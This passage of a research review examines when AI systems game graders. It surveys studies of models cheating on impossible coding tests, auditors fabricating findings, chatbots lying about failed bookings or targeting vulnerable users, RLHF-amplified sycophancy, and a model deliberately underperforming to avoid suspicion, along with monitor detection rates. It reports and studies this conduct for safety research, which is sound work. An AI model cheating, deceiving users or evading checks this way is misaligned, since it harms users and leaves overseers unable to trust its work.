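Even the refined checklists often failed to identify the better of two strong answers. They agreed with GPT-4.1's overall preference for 47.9% of such pairs, up from 40.3%. These figures are below 50% because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors. For pairs of weaker answers, agreement was 69.8%.

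Refinement makes full marks harder to get, so it may well increase the headroom. It still reduced gaming, because better answers could earn the new points and padded ones often could not. For this kind of gaming, how well the score tracks quality near the top therefore matters more than how far honest work falls below the maximum.

#### Gaming the judge and gaming the checklist

A system can collect points by exploiting a judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they asked three leading AI models whether the answers satisfied the checklist items that the judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as false only if all three models rejected it.

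During training, the share of false credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

With the weak judge, false credits became more common as the reward rose and the headroom therefore shrank. This does not show that less headroom causes more gaming, because the system may have made the easy honest improvements first, leaving the judge's mistakes as the main source of further points.

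A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the three models preferred the trained system on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklists, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained system's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the checklists' weight went to items that rewarded including something, and less than 9% to items that checked for errors or unwanted content.

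*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the points for each item. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as advice to call an ambulance, and it is much easier to produce. When Qwen3-4B was trained on medical checklists scored this way, its score for covering checklist items on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria for whether the answer suited the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

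The proposed remedy is to group related items and give credit only if the answer satisfies the whole group and avoids a specified serious failure. This is much harsher than adding up points for each item. If an answer has an independent 60% chance of satisfying each of three items, it earns 60% of the points on average under addition, but only 21.6% when it must satisfy all three. Honest scores would therefore fall, leaving more headroom. Training with grouped items still produced better answers than training with added items. The model trained on grouped items scored 35.0 for coverage and 36.8 for appropriateness, though the untrained model scored much higher on appropriateness, at 54.1.

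Nearly perfect scores don't prevent a model from gaming its judge either. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical checklists until its average training reward was about 98% of the maximum. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical questions it had not trained on, the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of 600 and then declined.

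The training judge gave this system close to the maximum score. But the system reached that score partly through answers that the judge scored higher even though they were no better, so the score was not evidence that honest work could earn full marks.

Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out a random part of each checklist at every training step, so that no single trick earned points every time. Leaving out about half the items raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on a science test. The average training reward on the full medical checklists hardly changed, at 97.6%, so the gap below the top score stayed almost the same. The answers improved because points became harder to get by gaming.

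## Whether systems manipulate more when honest scores fall short

AI systems tend to manipulate more when honesty scores badly and manipulation scores well. But the size of the gap between honest scores and the maximum poorly predicts how often they do it. On programming tasks that no honest answer could pass, the gap was as large as possible, yet one model cheated on from 1% to more than 85% of tasks, depending on its instructions.

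### Tasks with no honest solution

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built such tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short, self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software with many files. They changed the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. If a function should return 4, for example, the one-off version of the tests might require it to return 5, while the conflicting version would require both.

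The models could see and edit the tests, but Zhong and colleagues told them to prioritise the written instructions and leave the tests alone. Correct code always failed the tests, so any pass meant the model had cheated, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the headroom is 1, and all of it is a reserved gap because a better program could not earn any of it.

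The table shows how often two OpenAI models cheated on the conflicting version.

| Tasks and instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, loose instructions | over 85% | over 85% |
| Short problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Large software, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Large software, strict instructions and a way to stop | 9% | 12% |

The gap is the same in every row. GPT-5 was clearly able to cheat on most of the short problems, but it almost never did under the strict instructions, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong and not to tailor its code to the tests. Changing the wording made no significant difference to scores on the original, solvable problems.

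The strict instructions may have worked because they described an honest way to finish the task, or because they forbade cheating more clearly. Models could also end the task by submitting a short message asking for human help. The message didn't pass the tests, so the gap in the recorded score stayed the same. This option may have reduced cheating because it gave the models something honest to do, or because ending the task removed any later chance to cheat. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models.

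Repeated failure seems to have made models only slightly more likely to cheat. Letting them submit up to ten times, with feedback on the failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on large software from 33% to 38%. If each submission had carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, ten submissions would have raised the rate to 98%. Whether a model cheated therefore depended mostly on the model and the task rather than on how many times it had failed.

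Detection matters more than usual when honest work scores 0. If a caught attempt also scores 0, cheating has a higher expected score than honest work whenever it has any chance of success. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on large software. By the break-even formula, to remove the incentive, a developer would need to score a caught attempt below about −0.16 if a monitor catches 86% of cheating, and below about −1.4 if it catches 42%.

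Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, although honest work still could not pass. It also made the models worse at the original problems, where seeing the tests had helped them write correct code. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that decline and stopped models from editing the tests, but they could still write code to fit them.

*ImpossibleBench* doesn't establish that the models cheated less on solvable tasks. A model that passed the original problems may or may not have cheated, which is why Zhong and colleagues made impossible versions. Stronger models generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. These models date from 2025. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by METR, an independent evaluator. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in it than in any other public model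 it had tested with the same agent software.

### Rewards for finding something wrong

*ImpossibleBench* tested models after training, so passing earned them no training reward. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case where training did reward the manipulation. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to question other AI models and report any worrying behaviour.

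The first reward tried was a score for how concerning the auditor's findings were, with production models as the subjects. An honest auditor scores poorly on this if the subject behaves well, however skilful its questions are. Another was a pass-or-fail reward on subjects whose instructions contained a planted hidden behaviour, where an honest auditor could get full marks by finding it. In both cases, training led the auditor to game the reward by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. An attainable top score was therefore not enough to prevent gaming, probably because a confident story was easier to produce than a real discovery.

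Comparing two investigations of the same subject worked better than scoring each one separately. Rosu and Wang also had to include subjects with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare. When such subjects made up half the training, the auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6 out of 100, and its audit quality rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

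The harmless subjects gave the auditor practice on cases where the right answer was to report nothing. If training rewarded that answer, honest work could now score well on those cases. But false alarms would also have started to lower the auditor's score, and either change could explain the improvement.

#### A disputed experiment on misleading people

A 2024 experiment seemed to show that ordinary RLHF taught models to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reported that the training made models better at convincing human evaluators but no more accurate. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice.

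Other researchers later inspected the code and found that it cut the stories short. They estimated that about 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question, so an honest model could do little better than guess. A fabricated argument could still score well because the reward model was not given the story and could judge only how convincing the argument sounded.

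These researchers repeated the experiment with full stories, a newer Llama model and revised prompts, and the result reversed, with accuracy rising above 70% as the reward increased. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, but it did not go back to raising its reward at the expense of accuracy. So a lack of honest ways to score well did not cause the problem by itself, though the shortened stories had seemed an obvious cause.

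The rerun covered only one version of one task and did not repeat the tests with people. Its result removes much of the support for the original claim on that task, but it can't show that RLHF never teaches models to mislead.

### Users who reward the wrong answer

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. They used a version of Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate conversations labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each round, they selected the conversations with the best and worst feedback, trained the model on them, and then collected new ones.

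The experiment had four settings. In one, users asked for support with personal problems such as addiction. In another, they asked the chatbot to make a booking, but the booking tool returned an error the users could not see. The other two involved advice about harmful choices and questions about politics. After training, the chatbot encouraged some users' harmful plans, told others that failed bookings had succeeded, and strongly agreed with extreme political opinions.

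In the booking task, as in *ImpossibleBench*, no honest reply could deliver what the user wanted. An honest reply could still have got a thumbs up from a user who valued candour. But deception had an advantage because a false confirmation got its thumbs up before the user could discover the problem.

In a further experiment, only 2% of users were open to manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and manipulated them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. This is unusually direct evidence that the same system can behave differently with different raters, depending on what each one rewards.

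It also shows why an average honest score can mislead a developer. Suppose 98% of users give honest advice a 1, and the other 2% give it a 0 and reward only harmful encouragement. The average honest score is 0.98. With the earlier beta of 0.05, a gap of 0.02 would multiply the odds of a bypass by only 1.5. For the vulnerable 2%, however, the gap is 1 and the multiplier is about 485 million. If the chatbot could not tell the two groups apart, encouraging everyone would earn an average of just 0.02 and would quickly die out. (Williams and colleagues used a different training method, so these figures are only an illustration.)

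The vulnerable users were already willing to give the top score to manipulative replies, so a developer could not have fixed the problem by making users more willing to give a thumbs up in general. These users rated both honest and manipulative replies differently from other users, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of low scores for honesty from the effect of high scores for manipulation.

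Mixing in safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using AI judges to remove suspicious conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. All the feedback came from other language models. Williams and colleagues say this feedback doesn't represent typical users in every setting, but argue that it only needs to be realistic for a small minority of users.

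#### Agreement that outscores correction

Sycophancy can arise whenever a rater prefers agreement to correction, even if the user isn't vulnerable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

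The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the kept answer more likely to be sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher, and more likely to be a truthful correction on the others. Reward models trained on comparisons have no top score, so this result concerns the gap between the scores of honest and sycophantic answers, not how far both fall below a maximum.

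The direction of the effect follows from their theory. For training with a KL penalty, they prove that sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(reward/beta) than correcting ones. (Beta here is the strength of the penalty; they use its reciprocal.) Because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores, the group with the higher average reward can have the lower average of e^(reward/beta).

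Raters who withhold top scores could make manipulation more likely. Suppose every correction gets 0.75, while 90% of agreeing answers get 0.5 and 10% get 1. The agreeing answers average only 0.55, but training with a beta of 0.05 still multiplies the odds of agreement by about 15, because the few that score 1 outweigh all the other answers. If one in ten corrections also got a 1, the odds of agreement would fall slightly instead. In this example, raters only need to give full marks to enough honest answers to compete with the best-scoring flattery, not to most of them.

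Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep agreement from increasing. In the example with no top marks for corrections, a developer would subtract about 0.13 from the score of every answer that endorsed the mistake. The developer would need a reliable way to detect such answers, and a system in training would learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

OpenAI had trouble of this kind in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on thumbs-up data from users. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's later explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. They suggest that bias towards agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with thumbs-up data rather than an annotator's scores, because a mistaken user will tend to prefer an answer that repeats the mistake.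 They did not test this conjecture.

The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that feedback from real users can make a deployed system more sycophantic, but much weaker evidence about reluctance to give top scores. A thumbs up is already the top score, so flattery could raise the reward only with users who would otherwise have given an honest answer a thumbs down or no rating.

### Changing what a model expects the grader to reward

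Højmark and colleagues' promise-breaking experiment, described earlier, comes closer to testing the effect of expected scores, because it changed what versions of o3 believed about their grader. An honest model should expect to fail if it believes the grader rewards finished tasks, and to score well if it believes the grader rewards honesty.

With the first grader, the late version of o3 broke its promise about as often as it had before seeing any of the invented documents. Most of the difference in promise-breaking between the two graders therefore came from learning that honesty would be rewarded. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to reduce manipulation by giving honest work high scores.

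However, the documents changed two expectations: a model that read about a grader that rewards honesty would expect both a better score for keeping its promise and a worse one for breaking it. The two sets of documents also gave opposite accounts of what company leaders wanted. Both sets discussed honesty at length, which probably made the models more honest in general. The early version broke its promise less often after reading either set. Nobody promised a model a particular score regardless of what it did, which is what the guaranteed-reward proposals discussed earlier would do.

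The pattern reappeared in a second task, where a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report. Beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early version but a large effect on the late one.

#### Matters of style

Højmark and colleagues also tested choices with no moral content, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. In the invented documents, the grader favored one style, while users, company leaders or European law favored the other. They took four versions of o3 from different points in training and trained 36 copies of each, covering every pair of authorities, three matters of style and both directions of preference. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

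Later versions sided with the grader more strongly. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When two other authorities conflicted, such as users and company leaders, the results changed comparatively little over training, so the models had not simply become more responsive to anything they read in the documents.

Models that had learned to cheat on tests were especially sensitive to the grader's preference. For an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, reversing the documents shifted the choice between two ways of writing a list by an average of 33 percentage points towards that preference. For a version trained to cheat, the shift was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the version trained to cheat.

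Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, warns against treating cheating and reward-seeking as the same thing. A system can learn a trick that raises its reward without having any concept of a grader, and a model that does think about its grader may decide not to cheat because it expects to get caught. By the break-even formula, the second model would refrain from cheating only while it believed cheating was unlikely to succeed.

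*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the same effect when it applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The study was a training-course project and covered only one family of models, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not produce reward-seeking in every model, or at least not enough for this method to detect.

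Models may also recognise when they are in such an experiment. In some of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, a model sided with users because it reasoned that the real graders would reward it for doing so. A developer who saw only the model's actions would count this as honest behaviour.

#### When a perfect score looks suspicious

A system that understands how people check its work might avoid the top score. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution. Its stated reason was that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

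Strict raters may also make tampering easier to detect, which the simple comparison of gaps leaves out. If honest work never gets a 5, every 5 in the database is suspicious, and a developer can check them all. If 30% of honest answers get a 5, a forged one is much harder to spot. A system that expected the check could write in a 4 instead, but it could earn that score with excellent honest work. Withholding top scores could therefore increase what a system gains from successful tampering but make tampering less likely to succeed.

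If a reluctant rater gives excellent work a 4, tampering breaks even at a 75% chance of success. If the developer checks every 5, detects half of the forgeries and scores those 1, forging a 5 earns an average of 3, which is less than the 4 for honest work. This deters forgery only if the developer actually makes the checks, and it doesn't stop the system from influencing the rater, because a flattered rater will confirm that she meant to give a 5.

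### How reward-seeking spreads during training

Models could come to think about graders more during training even if doing so did not earn them higher scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to predict how traits change in training. The formula relates how much a trait spreads to its covariance with reward, which measures how much the two rise and fall together.

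In a simulation with GRPO, reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality. A trait that didn't affect the reward still became more common if good answers happened to have it, and less common if bad ones did. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread. So a habit of thinking about graders might become more common in o3 because it earned reward, or because it tended to accompany other habits that did.

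*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, since working out what a grader rewards can help with almost any task.

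If that is right, low honest scores in a few environments could affect behaviour in all of them. Suppose a model trains in 100 environments. In ten of them, honest work falls short, and thinking about the grader raises the reward by 0.2. In the other 90, honest work already does well, and thinking about the grader lowers the reward by 0.01. The average effect is a gain of 0.011, so if the model applied the same habit everywhere, it would learn to think about the grader even in the 90 environments where doing so slightly lowers the reward. If it learned a separate habit for each environment, it would think about the grader only in the ten where that helps.

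Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to treat some users differently from others, so training does not always produce general habits. Much may depend on how easily a system can tell where manipulation will work. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares training to updating a prior belief, in which a motive's final strength depends on both how plausible it was at the outset and how much reward it brought.

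### Separating the gap from everything else

Difficult tasks lower honest scores, but they also affect cheating in other ways. They involve more steps, which gives a system more opportunities to cheat, and they produce work that is harder to check. The monitors in *ImpossibleBench* missed far more cheating in large software projects than in short problems, although honest work scored 0 on both. Difficulty can also make instructions more ambiguous. When a test contradicts the written specification, it may be unclear which of the two the developer got wrong.

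None of these experiments changed only the rater's willingness to give the top score. A developer could isolate this effect by training two copies of a model on the same tasks with two simulated raters. The raters would score all work the same way, except that one would give excellent work a 4 and the other a 5. Both copies would start with the same small chance of tampering with their own record to give themselves a 5. If honest answers were already excellent and tampering always succeeded, the KL-penalty formula with a beta of 0.05 predicts that training would raise the odds of tampering 148-fold with the rater who gives a 4 and leave them unchanged with the rater who gives a 5.

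The comparison would be informative only if the copies produced excellent work, since the two raters score all other work the same way. The researchers would also need tasks on which they could verify excellence without relying on either rater. They would then have to repeat the experiment, giving the copies a chance to flatter the rater instead of altering the record, because a result about tampering might not apply to influencing the rater.
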